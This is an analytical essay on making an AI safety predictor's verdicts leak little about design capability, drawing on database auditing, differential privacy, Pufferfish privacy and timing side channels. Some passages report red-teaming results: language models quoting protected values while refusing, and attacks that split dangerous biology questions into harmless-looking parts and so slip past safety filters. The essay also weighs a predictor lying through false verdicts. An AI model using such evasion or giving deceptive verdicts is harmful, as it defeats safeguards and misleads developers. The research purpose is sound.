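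An auditor that refuses whenever any possible answer would expose someone can make a database of yes/no data unusable. Suppose an asker wants to know how many of two people have a certain illness. The answer could be "two", which would reveal both people's status, so the auditor has to refuse every question of this kind. As Shmatikov points out, this is a reason for auditors to look at the actual data, but then their refusals can leak information. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also give a probabilistic definition, under which an answer is a breach only if it changes the probability that a value lies in some small range by too much. They showed that simulatable auditors can handle questions about maximums under the strict definition and questions about sums under the probabilistic one.

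For safety verdicts, a similar rule might be to refuse whenever any possible verdict would more than double the asker's belief that the design is capable. "Dangerous" would raise a belief of 20% to 71%, so the predictor would refuse to give a verdict on all 100 designs in the running example, including the 86 it would have called "safe". A developer who starts at 50% would get an answer, because "dangerous" would raise that belief only to 91%. With these danger rates, the predictor would answer anyone who starts at about 44% or more.

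This suits the careful developer, who could submit test results showing that the design probably works and receive a verdict in return. Refusals would remain predictable as long as the predictor estimated the asker's starting belief only from the evidence they submitted. But a rival could submit invented results. Someone who claimed a belief of 50% but really held one of 20% would get a verdict that could more than triple their real belief.

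The definition also has to change to fit a predictor. A database contains facts the asker doesn't have, but a predictor may work entirely from public data and the submitted design. In principle, an asker with enough skill and computing power could then predict any refusal, even under the rule "refuse if the design looks promising". That rule would count as simulatable even though each refusal reveals the predictor's assessment of the design. To exclude such rules, the definition has to limit the simulator to reasoning the asker could realistically do. The decision to refuse should also come before any evaluation of the design, because a slow refusal could otherwise show that an evaluation took place.

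### Why random refusals are not enough

Designers might try to hide the meaningful refusals among random ones. For example, the predictor could refuse all 20 capable designs and a random subset of the 80 incapable ones.

| Share of incapable designs refused | Chance that a refused design is capable | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.72 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.17 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 |

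Even when the predictor refuses half of the incapable designs, it leaks slightly more than if it had given every design a yes/no verdict. One reason is that any design that receives a verdict is certainly incapable, so a rival can discard it. The leak disappears only when the predictor is equally likely to refuse capable and incapable designs, which under this rule means refusing everything.

An asker can also undo the protection by asking repeatedly. If the predictor makes a new random choice each time, an incapable design has a 50% chance of getting a verdict on each attempt, while a capable design never gets one. After ten refusals in a row, an asker who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the design was capable would be 99.6% sure of it.

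Reusing the same choice to refuse or answer each time a design is submitted, like reusing the same noise, works only if the predictor can recognise the design when it is reworded. Dwork notes in a review that if askers can phrase questions freely enough, no program can always tell whether two questions are equivalent. Random refusals can provide a formal privacy guarantee, but only if the predictor refuses capable and incapable designs at similar rates.

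### Refusing compared with lying

A system can also protect a secret by lying. Researchers on controlled query evaluation have compared lying with refusal in detail. They study databases that answer yes/no questions about logical statements, with a censor that checks each true answer and changes any that would help the user infer a secret.

Whether refusing or lying gives more useful answers depends partly on what the user knows. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) considers users who don't know which statements are secret, and concludes that refusal can give more useful answers while protecting the same secrets. In 2001, Biskup and Piero Bonatti extended the comparison to users who know which statements the system would protect but not whether those statements are true. In that setting, neither method is better in every case.

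A system that lies to protect several secrets can end up contradicting itself. Suppose it must hide that design A is capable and that design B is capable, and both are. A user asks whether at least one of them is capable, and the system truthfully says yes. If the user then asks about each design, the system has to deny that A is capable and that B is capable. Those denials contradict its first answer, so the user knows that something is wrong. To avoid this, the system must lie in its first answer and say that neither design is capable. In general, a lying system has to protect every statement of the form "this secret or that one is true", even if nobody would have minded revealing it.

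A system that refuses can admit that at least one design is capable and then decline to say more. Like an auditor, it must also refuse to discuss design A when the true answer is a harmless "no", because if it refused only when A was capable, the refusal would reveal the capability. Biskup and Bonatti later proved that combining lies and refusals can give more useful answers than using either alone.

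These comparisons measure only how many useful answers survive, not what happens to someone who acts on a lie. In the running example, incapable designs are called "dangerous" 5% of the time, so the verdict stops revealing capability if capable designs receive it no more often than that. To achieve this by lying, the predictor would have to call nine of the ten dangerous capable designs "safe". A false verdict adds the most danger for these nine, because they work and a developer would now feel free to build them. The three-answer format from the privacy funnel hides capability just as well, but gives the same nine designs the true answer "dangerous if capable, otherwise safe".

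The predictor could also be made to give false warnings, labeling 36 safe but incapable designs "dangerous". Half of the incapable designs would then receive a warning, the same share as among capable designs. These false warnings would do less damage because the designs would not have worked anyway. But only 14 of the 50 warnings would be true, and developers who discovered this would have little reason to heed later warnings.

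Lying would also undermine the safety argument for Bengio and colleagues' Predictor, because that argument relies on the Predictor's answers not depending on their likely effects. A refusal rule outside the Predictor can withhold an answer without changing how the Predictor arrives at it. Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* also describes the common view that keeping secrets is generally permissible and lying is generally wrong.

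### Neither confirm nor deny

Governments have a standard refusal for cases where even admitting that a secret exists would reveal too much. In 1975, the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the US Central Intelligence Agency for records of its attempts to stop the press from reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. In Phillippi v. CIA (1976), a federal appeals court accepted that an agency might need to reply this way, but required it to justify the reply publicly in as much detail as possible.

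The reply "we can neither confirm nor deny" protects a secret only if the agency also uses it when there is nothing to hide. If officials say "we have no such records" whenever that is true, the reply reveals that the records exist. Each plain denial makes the reply more revealing in the remaining cases, but an agency may be tempted to give one because it is often convenient and seems harmless at the time.

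A predictor could apply this principle by either clearing a design as safe or refusing to confirm or deny that it is dangerous. It would refuse for all 14 dangerous designs and for the same 36 safe, incapable designs that the cautious liar would call dangerous. Each reply would cover 50 designs, exactly ten of them capable, so neither reply would change the asker's belief about capability. Every cleared design would be safe.

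Careful developers would lose little, because all ten designs that are both capable and safe get clearance. A developer who already knows that a design works can therefore infer from a refusal that it is dangerous. Developers who don't know whether their designs work can't infer this, because 36 safe designs also go without clearance. For them, the replies provide 0.157 bits of information about danger, compared with 0.26 bits for the best format that leaks nothing.

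This format has the same requirements as the three-answer one, including fixed random choices. If an asker can resubmit a design under another description, a safe design will eventually be cleared and a dangerous one never will, so the refusals would amount to the yes/no verdict they replaced. A reader who knows from another source that a refused design is safe can also conclude that it does not work.

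### When silence is voluntary

Economists have a well-known argument that silence reveals a secret whenever disclosure is voluntary. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set it out in 1981, and it is now known as unravelling. Suppose inspectors rate used cars from 1 to 10, with each rating equally common, and give the certificate to the seller. The argument needs five premises:

1. The seller has the rating, and buyers know this.
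2. The seller can prove the rating at no cost and cannot forge a better one.
3. The seller wants buyers to think as highly of the car as possible.
4. The seller sees the rating before deciding whether to show it.
5. Buyers understand all of this and draw the obvious conclusions.

If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume that a car was average, with a rating of 5.5. Sellers with a 6 or better would therefore show their certificates. Buyers would then know that a silent seller's car was rated between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs. That would leave ratings of 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. Sellers with a 2 would follow, since the average of the last two ratings is 1.5. In the end, only sellers with a 1 would stay silent, and buyers would know that any silent seller's car was rated 1.

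Shmatikov compares an auditor's refusals to those of witnesses such as Oliver North, who declined on constitutional grounds to answer questions about the Iran-Contra arms deal. A witness who can answer some questions and decline others is in much the same position as the seller, and listeners tend to assume that the withheld answers would have been damaging.

The premises about the seller's wishes and choice don't hold for a predictor bound by a fixed rule, because it has no stake in what readers think of a design and doesn't look at a verdict and then decide whether to release it. The premise that the seller has the rating may fail too, because the predictor sometimes lacks the evidence to judge a design. If it gives the same reply in those cases, readers can't assume that it is hiding something. The rule limits how much readers can learn from a refusal, and if the rule is simulatable, they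 learn nothing.

These differences last only while the rule is actually fixed. If the company that runs the predictor can choose to withhold particular verdicts, readers will ask why, and the argument then applies to the company.

The same reasoning applies to developers who receive verdicts privately and may publish them. With the five risk categories used earlier, a developer whose design was rated "very low" would want to publish that verdict. Developers rated "low" would then want to publish theirs, and so on up the scale, until silence implied a rating of "very high". A rival could infer from that silence that the predictor gave the design at least a 78% chance of working. In practice this process may stop early, because some developers want investors to suspect that a design is powerful, and others never asked for a verdict. A regulator could prevent the inference by deciding in advance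 that developers must publish every verdict or none.

### Refusals by current AI systems

Language models sometimes reveal a secret in the refusal itself. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (September 2026), Lee and Lee gave nine model configurations trade documents containing protected details, such as exporters' names, and instructed them to keep those details out of their answers. Lee and Lee then tried to get the models to reveal the details. The final answer contained a protected value in 52 of 895 trials, and in 27 of those 52 the model quoted the value while refusing the request. A system that counted refusals would have recorded all 27 as successes.

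Most of the leaks came from a few of the nine configurations, and three never leaked. In a related experiment, Lee and Lee had a separate program remove the protected fields before the documents reached the models. None of the 439 answers then contained a protected value, and the models still completed 219 of 220 legitimate requests. But the program recognised only named fields, and protected values in free text or other unexpected places got through in all seven cases the researchers could check.

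Nobody can remove capability detail from a predictor in this way, because the predictor infers that detail itself. But a separate program could issue the refusals, using the same fixed sentence every time. A predictor that wrote its own might reply, "I cannot discuss whether the new memory component is what makes this agent work", which would reveal that the component exists and suggest that it matters.

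AI companies have been moving away from flat refusals. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on whether they judged a request to be malicious. The result depended heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when asked one question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

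A model trained with safe-completions can answer fully, give general guidance without the dangerous specifics, or decline with a brief reason and suggest alternatives. During reinforcement learning, its reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The model can also score well on helpfulness by offering a useful alternative to the user's request.

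Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%.

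The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the smaller safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

These tests measured whether each answer broke OpenAI's rules or could cause harm, not what a reader could infer from it. General guidance can be a safe response to a request for bomb-making instructions, because the danger lies mostly in the specifics, but in a safety verdict it may be the most valuable part. A rival who reads "This design is dangerous mainly because it can plan over several weeks" learns that the design works and what it is good at, even though the sentence contains no technical detail. An asker can also learn from the kind of response the model chooses. If it gives general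 guidance about most designs and declines to discuss a few, those few will attract attention.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to explain their refusals and suggest safer alternatives. A predictor can do this without revealing capability detail if its explanation depends only on the question. For example, it could tell every asker that it assesses agents with long-term memory only if the asker submits test results, and list the tests it accepts.

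## Adding noise and keeping a leakage budget

A predictor can answer every question and still protect a secret if some of its answers are wrong at random. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, illustrate this with randomised response, a survey method for asking people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each participant tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has done the thing in question says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4, so a "yes" doesn't prove that the person has done it. The researchers can still estimate the fraction p who have done it, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. For example, 35% saying "yes" suggests that about 20% have done it.

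Differential privacy turns this into a general guarantee. Suppose M is a randomised procedure for answering questions about a database, and x and y are two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S]

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how far an answer can shift the odds about one record. If ε is 0.1, the odds change by at most 11%. If ε is 1, they can change by a factor of up to 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate answers. Randomised response has an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, because one kind of participant is three times as likely as the other to give a particular answer.

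A rule that uses no randomness can satisfy differential privacy only if it gives the same answer for every database. If two databases produce different answers, changing one into the other a record at a time must change the answer at some step. An analyst who knew all the other records could then use the answer to tell the two versions of that record apart. Thresholds and rounding therefore can't provide differential privacy by themselves.

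### Adding up the cost

The leakage bounds on separate answers add up, a property called composition. If one answer leaks at most ε₁ and another at most ε₂, the two together leak at most ε₁ + ε₂, because the factors by which they shift the odds multiply. This holds even if the asker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. A designer can therefore set a leakage budget, subtract each answer's ε, and stop answering when the budget runs out. Some limit is unavoidable, since Dwork and Roth warn that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy".

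Simple addition overstates the likely total when there are many answers, because some shift the odds up and others shift them down. If the designer accepts a small probability δ that the limit fails, k answers with a cost of ε each have a total cost of at most

ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + kε × (e^ε − 1)

For small ε, this bound grows roughly with the square root of k. Dwork and Roth give the example of Bob, whose records appear in 10,000 databases over his lifetime. To keep his total privacy loss within 1, simply adding the losses would limit each database to an ε of 0.0001. Under the square-root bound, each can use about 0.00125, with a chance of roughly one in 80 trillion that the total exceeds 1.

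### Silence at a known price

The sparse vector technique deducts from the leakage budget only for answers above a threshold, however many fall below it. It applies to questions whose answers change by at most 1 when one record changes, such as how many patients have a certain illness. It adds random noise to the threshold and keeps the noisy threshold secret. It then adds fresh noise to each count and reports only whether the noisy count is above or below the noisy threshold. After an "above", it deducts from the budget and draws a new noisy threshold.

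They do reduce accuracy somewhat. With an ε of 1 and a 95% chance of success, Dwork and Roth's formula allows an error of 85 people for a thousand questions and 140 for a million, if only the last count is close to the threshold. The technique is also easy to get wrong. In *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, Lyu, Su and Li (2016) found that most of its variants were not private. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) includes a computer-checked proof for a version in which the asker fixes all the questions in advance.

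Another method, propose-test-release, may decline to answer. It suits statistics such as the median, which one record usually changes very little but occasionally changes a lot. The analyst proposes a limit on how much any one record could change the answer in this database. The procedure counts how many records would have to change before that limit failed, and adds noise to the count. If the noisy count is high enough, the procedure releases the answer with noise scaled to the proposed limit; otherwise it declines. In one version with an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the noisy count has to exceed about 14.

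In propose-test-release, the decision to decline depends on the data, which is what made the database auditor's refusals so revealing. Without noise in the test, a refusal could expose a record. Suppose half the values in a database are zero and half are a million, and ties go to the lower value. The median is zero, but removing one zero makes it a million, so an exact test would decline. If the database had one more zero, adding or removing one record could not move the median, and the test would answer. Adding noise to the test makes two databases that differ in one record almost equally likely to produce a refusal. Unlike a simulatable refusal, this refusal still leaks a little, and the designer can count that leakage against the budget.

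Both methods look attractive for safety verdicts. "Dangerous" is the less common answer and reveals more about capability, so a designer might want to count only "dangerous" verdicts against the leakage budget.

### When the general fact is the secret

Differential privacy relies on each secret having little influence on the answer. One patient changes a count of thousands by at most 1, so a little noise hides that patient. In the second version of the running example, changing c from 0 to 1 raises the probability of danger from 0.05 to 0.5. To hide a difference that large with an ε of 1, the sparse vector technique would add noise with an average size of 0.9 to the threshold and 1.8 to each probability. Probabilities range only from 0 to 1, so this much noise would make the verdicts close to random.

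Differential privacy also has a different purpose, which is to protect individual records while letting analysts learn general facts. Dwork and Roth describe a study showing that smoking causes cancer. The finding may raise a smoker's insurance premiums, but they don't count this as a leak, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's record. In a safety verdict, the secret is itself a general fact, "this kind of design works." If a predictor learned from many companies' confidential test reports, differential privacy would suit the narrower task of keeping any one report from noticeably affecting a verdict. The verdicts could still reveal what the reports collectively imply about which designs work.

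A designer might instead require that no verdict ever help anyone learn whether a design works. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed similarly that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that someone could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this goal in general. Suppose a woman's exact height is private, but someone knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing that average height then reveals hers, even if she isn't in the database.

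The proof works for any release that conveys enough information the reader could not have guessed. Someone who has the data uses that information as a key to scramble a secret. The scrambled secret is meaningless by itself, but anyone who also has the release can unscramble it.

A verdict can serve as the key in the same way. Suppose design B is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, regardless of whether design A works. An insider who knows both facts writes a note with either "A works exactly if B is dangerous" or "A works exactly if B is safe", whichever is true. The note alone doesn't change the reader's 20% belief that A works. Once the predictor gives a truthful verdict on B, the reader knows whether A works.

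Dwork and Naor call their adversary "arguably contrived", and few rivals will find such a note, but a rival may well know that its own design differs from a competitor's only in ways that don't affect capability. A published verdict on the competitor's design then gives the rival evidence about its own. Dwork and Naor could not rule out such side knowledge, so they argued for a relative guarantee, which limits how much difference one person's participation makes.

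### Naming the secret

Pufferfish privacy, which Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala developed, lets the designer choose what to protect. As *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) explains, the designer lists the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets an asker should not be able to tell apart, and the probability distributions that could plausibly have produced the data. Each answer must then be nearly as likely under one secret in a pair as under the other. According to *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022), differential privacy is the special case in which the pairs are databases that differ in one record and every distribution is allowed. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) points out that Pufferfish can release some features of the data, as long as the sensitive ones stay hidden.

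For a safety verdict, the pair is "this design is capable" and "this design is not capable", and the distributions contain the danger rates. An ε of 0.78, for example, would mean that no answer changes the odds that a design is capable by more than a factor of 2.2. The exact yes/no verdict has an ε of 2.3, because an answer of "dangerous" multiplies those odds by ten.

*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) is probably the closest existing work. It uses the Pufferfish framework to protect facts about a whole dataset, such as a hospital's mortality rate. This is closer to hiding which kinds of design are effective than protecting one patient's record would be. But the guarantee holds only for the distributions the mechanism's designer listed, and nobody has reliable danger rates for new kinds of agents.

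Pufferfish also lacks a general rule for adding up leakage across answers. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one answer reveals nothing about the secret but two can reveal it completely. The procedure outputs the real database alongside an invented one in which the secret has the opposite value. The database in which the secret is true always comes first, so one output doesn't show which is real. If someone runs the procedure again and the invented database changes, the one that stays the same must be real. The three-answer format from the privacy funnel has a similar weakness if the predictor makes a new random choice each time.

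Bai and colleagues proved that Pufferfish privacy losses add up reliably, even after an asker processes the answers, only if the procedures also satisfy inequalities like those of differential privacy. These inequalities compare individual databases, whereas Pufferfish compares the average over all databases in which a secret is true with the average over those in which it is false. The researchers also showed how to turn differentially private procedures into Pufferfish ones whose privacy losses add up, by accounting for how strongly one part of the data influences the rest.

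### Noisy verdicts

The simplest noisy verdict uses randomised response, in which the predictor works out the true verdict and flips it at random a quarter of the time. In the running example, half of the 20 capable designs still receive "dangerous", but so do 22 of the 80 incapable ones. A "dangerous" verdict now raises the asker's belief that a design is capable from 20% to only 31%, compared with 71% for the exact verdict. Whatever the danger rates, a verdict with this much noise can't change the odds of any fact by more than a factor of three.

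But the predictor also calls a quarter of the dangerous designs "safe", which defeats much of the purpose of asking it. On average, 3.5 of every 100 designs are dangerous but cleared, and 2.5 of those work.

One-sided noise avoids this. The predictor changes a quarter of its "safe" verdicts to "dangerous" but never does the reverse, so every dangerous design still receives a warning and every "safe" verdict is true. On average, the warnings go to 12.5 capable designs and 23 incapable ones, so a "dangerous" verdict raises the estimated probability that a design is capable to 35%. Either verdict now changes the odds of capability by a factor of at most 2.2, down from 10. Even if the danger rates are wrong, a warning can't multiply the odds of any fact by more than four. A "safe" verdict has no such limit, because it proves that the design is safe, but that matters less when the conclusion being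 protected is that a design works.

One-sided noise causes false alarms, and about 61% of the warnings are false. A developer who already knows that a design works can take a warning more seriously, since it has an 80% chance of being right. But a quarter of the designs that are both capable and safe also receive warnings, so a developer who always obeys them will waste those designs. Developers who don't know whether their designs work have more reason to ignore warnings, and may get used to doing so.

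A little one-sided noise helps. Turning a tenth of the "safe" verdicts into warnings lowers the belief after a warning from 71% to 49%. Turning half of them into warnings lowers it to 26%, but then half of all safe designs receive a false alarm.

Drawing fresh noise for every submission would undermine this protection. Two "dangerous" verdicts on the same design would multiply the odds of capability by 4.9, slightly more than the 4.7 obtained by counting a factor of 2.17 for each. With more repeats, the factor approaches 10, the same as for an exact verdict. Counting each verdict separately therefore understates the leak, a small case of the problem that Bai and colleagues describe, and a cautious designer would count each warning as a factor of four, the general limit.

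### Returning a blank at random

The random-blank method that Glukhov and colleagues designed for language models keeps every answer truthful. The user receives the model's answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. To find t, the designer divides the leakage allowed per question by the most that any question could leak on average. If the result is more than 1, the model can always answer. Because the blanks don't depend on the content of the answer, they reveal nothing, and the average leakage shrinks in proportion to t.

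Their composition theorem bounds the total leakage from a series of questions. If each answer leaks at most ε bits, k answers together leak at most kε bits plus a term for how strongly the answers depend on one another once the protected fact is known. That term is zero if the protected fact determines the answers or makes them independent of each other.

Suppose a budget of 0.5 bits must cover twenty verdicts, each of which would leak 0.155 bits if released. That allows 0.025 bits per verdict, so t, the fraction of verdicts released, is 0.025 / 0.155, or about 0.16. The predictor has to blank the other 84%, and the asker can expect to receive about three of the twenty.

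This is a simplification, because Glukhov and colleagues use the one-sided leakage measure and take the worst case over all questions and a set of starting beliefs. The 0.155-bit figure is mutual information for an asker who starts at 20%. For an asker who starts at 44%, the same verdict leaks 0.21 bits, and the predictor would have to blank 88% of the verdicts. If the designers couldn't rule out that danger and capability always go together, a verdict could leak a full bit, and the predictor would have to blank 97.5% of them.

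The table compares the noisy formats with the random blanks, using the same 100 designs.

| Format | Dangerous designs called "safe" | Belief in capability after "dangerous" | Information about danger (bits) | Leakage about capability (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verdict | 0% | 71% | 0.58 | 0.155 |
| A quarter of verdicts flipped | 25% | 31% | 0.09 | 0.026 |
| A quarter of "safe" verdicts turned into "dangerous" | 0% | 35% | 0.24 | 0.055 |
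| 84% of verdicts blanked | 0% | 71% | 0.09 | 0.025 |

Flipping and blanking leak almost the same number of bits, but they protect against different things. Flipping makes every answer less informative, while blanking only makes answers rarer, so each "dangerous" that gets through reveals as much as before. With blanking, a rival who keeps submitting new designs needs about 44 submissions to get a "dangerous" verdict, instead of seven. This does little more than delay a rival with hundreds of candidates that are easy to produce.

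A simple counter would achieve about the same as the random blanks. The predictor could give three exact verdicts, using 0.465 bits, and then stop. The careful developer would probably prefer this, because they could choose which three designs to ask about.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved two results about how much benefit honest users lose. If blanks are worthless to these users, random blanking leaves them with a fraction t of the original benefit, here 16%. A general trade-off theorem limits how much an honest user can learn under any method that keeps to the allowance. The most they can learn is the sum of the allowance, the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain if the protected fact were known, and whatever the answer reveals in favour of harmless conclusions.

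In the running example, 0.43 bits of uncertainty about danger remain once capability is known. The limit is therefore about 0.45 bits, plus any information that the design does not work. Random blanking provides only 0.09 bits. The three-answer format provides 0.26 bits without leakage, so much of the loss occurs because blanking is crude. But the three-answer format needs a predictor that can judge both capability and danger, while the noisy and blanked formats need only the verdict.

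### Related questions and colluding askers

Fixing the noise for each design doesn't protect a secret that several designs share. Suppose three designs use the same new memory component, and each is capable if and only if the component works. If the dangers and the noise are otherwise independent, three "dangerous" verdicts with one-sided noise raise the belief that the component works from 20% to 72%, as much as one exact warning would. The leakage budget should therefore be set for the protected fact, here whether the component works, and every verdict that bears on that fact should count against the budget.

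Someone then has to recognise which questions are related. Dwork and Roth show that if an analyst asks almost the same question twice, a system can point to the earlier answer and use no more of the leakage budget. But, as with random refusals, the system may not recognise a reworded question.

Current safety filters often miss attacks that split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones. When Glukhov and colleagues had a small language model split each dangerous biology question into six such questions, the filters raised an average of 0.34 flags per attack. Attempts to force a forbidden answer raised an average of 1.15 flags, although they extracted only about half as much protected knowledge.

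Colluding askers can also get around a per-account budget. The asker who needed 98 bits to settle 100 design choices could collect them through 196 accounts with 0.5 bits each. A budget shared by all askers prevents this, because the composition limit doesn't depend on who holds the answers. But for any one protected fact, a shared budget of 0.5 bits would allow only three exact verdicts, or nine with one-sided noise, across all askers. A rival could deliberately use these up to keep competitors from getting verdicts.

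If the predictor deducts from the leakage budget only for "dangerous" verdicts, as in the sparse vector technique, every asker who can see the remaining budget could also tell when someone else had received a "dangerous" verdict. Deducting the same amount for every verdict would prevent that, but "safe" verdicts would then use up the budget too.

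## Timing, length and wording

A leakage budget covers only the answers a predictor is designed to give. Askers can also learn from signals such as an answer's delay, length and wording, which security researchers call side channels.

The best-known example comes from cryptography. Kocher showed in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) that the time a computer takes to decrypt messages can reveal its secret key. Some decryption programs work through the key one binary digit at a time and do an extra multiplication for every 1, so the key affects the total time. With enough accurate timings of known messages, an attacker could work out the entire key, not just a rough fact such as the number of 1s.

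A predictor that answers only "safe" or "dangerous" can leak capability detail in a similar way. Suppose it answers "safe" within a second for 72 of the safe, incapable designs in the running example, because they plainly won't run, and takes a minute on every other design.

| | Quick "safe" | Slow "safe" | Slow "dangerous" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Not capable | 72 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
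| Total | 72 | 14 | 14 | 100 |

The verdicts are the same as before, but a slow "safe" now raises the asker's belief that the design is capable from 20% to 71%, as much as "dangerous" does. A quick "safe" shows that the design doesn't work. The information leaked about capability rises from 0.155 to 0.48 bits.

### Fixed release times

Adding a random delay to each answer gives limited protection, because an attacker can collect more timings and average out the delays. The number of timings needed grows roughly with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack needs 1,000 timings when they vary by about 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second raises that to 10 million, which Kocher still considers too small a safety margin.

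The standard remedy, called bucketing, is to hold each answer until the next of a few fixed release times. Köpf and Dürmuth proposed it for cryptographic systems in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks* (2009).

Bucketing holds each answer until the next of a few fixed release times, much as rounding limits a probability to a few values. With release times of 1, 10 and 60 minutes, an answer that is ready after 3 minutes is released at 10, so the asker learns only which range the delay was in. Bucketing only delays the answer, whereas rounding gives the developer a less accurate one. A set of k release times can carry at most log2(k) bits, which is 1.58 bits for three. By comparison, an asker who can measure delays of up to ten seconds to the nearest millisecond can distinguish 10,000 values, which can carry 13.3 bits. Together with a yes/no verdict, the three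 release times make six possible observations, which can carry at most 2.58 bits.

The leakage from many answers depends on whether the attacker knows what the system was working on each time. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, assume that the system uses blinding, which means scrambling each input at random before processing it. The attacker then can't match timings to inputs, so only the number of times each delay occurs matters. With O possible delays and n measurements, the leakage is at most

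log2 C(n + O − 1, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Dantas, Gay and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior* (2018), give the example of a program with a 512-bit key and 512 possible delays. After 153 measurements, the bound is 512 bits, enough for the whole key. With three release times, it falls to 14 bits.

A predictor can't use blinding, because it has to read a design to judge it. The asker knows which design produced which delay, so the order of the delays matters, and the bound becomes n × log2(O) bits for n answers and O possible release times. For 153 answers and three release times, that is 242 bits, compared with 14 if the order didn't matter.

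Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, show that an asker can reach this weaker limit. Their example system always returns the same answer, but after one of two delays, depending on whether a digit of the secret chosen by the asker is 0 or 1. Asking about each digit in turn reveals an n-digit secret in n questions. In the example of the 100 designs, bucketing fails in the same way if the release times are one second and one minute, because the asker can still tell quick answers from slow ones.

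A stricter method, which Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers proposed in 2010, is to release answers on a schedule. In *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, they warn that the time of an observable action, such as sending a packet of data, can in principle carry unlimited information. In a simple version of the method, the system releases one answer per second. Whenever an answer isn't ready, the interval doubles, and it never shrinks again. The timing then reveals only when the doublings happened. With at most ten doublings, which would lengthen the interval to about 17 minutes, the timing of 1,000 answers can leak no more than 78 bits. If each answer could instead be released at any of three times, the limit would be 1,585 bits. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard limits leakage in a similar way, because it reveals something new only when the displayed score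 changes.

With a single release time, the delay is always the same and so leaks nothing, but every answer has to wait for the slowest one. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) adds that a program with a constant running time must either cut its input short or reveal an upper limit on the input's size. These drawbacks are modest for a developer who will spend months building an agent and can wait until noon the next day for a verdict, but much more serious for a guardrail that has to approve an agent's actions one by one.

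Some designs may still need more time than the schedule allows. Dantas and colleagues describe two options for a late answer, releasing it as soon as it is ready or dropping it. Either would reveal that the design is unusually hard to assess, and dropping the answer amounts to a refusal that depends on the design. A better option for a predictor is to report its best estimate when time runs out.

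Real computers also miss their release times slightly, by amounts that can vary with the work they have been doing. When Dantas and colleagues tested bucketing on Java programs, it cut the capacity of the timing channel by 78% to 84%. Kocher notes that even when a timer delays the answer, a change in power consumption can still reveal when the computation finished.

### Templates and free text

Encryption hides the words of a message but usually not its length. Someone watching a developer's connection could therefore tell "safe" (four letters) from "dangerous" (nine) without decrypting either. Padding both messages to the same length prevents this.

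Word choice can also leak information. A predictor that writes its own verdicts might call some designs "probably dangerous" and others "likely to be dangerous", and the difference might reflect something it has inferred about capability. To prevent this, ordinary software outside the predictor can insert the category into a fixed template, such as "This design is in the high-risk category." With five categories, the text can then carry no more than the 2.3 bits in the category itself.

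Developers will also want reasons, which a template can offer from a preset list. If the predictor must pick three reasons from a list of 16, there are 560 possible selections, so the reasons add at most 9.1 bits of information. If it can also choose their order, there are 3,360 possibilities, and the limit rises to 11.7 bits. Listing the reasons alphabetically removes the extra 2.6 bits and still gives the developer the same reasons.

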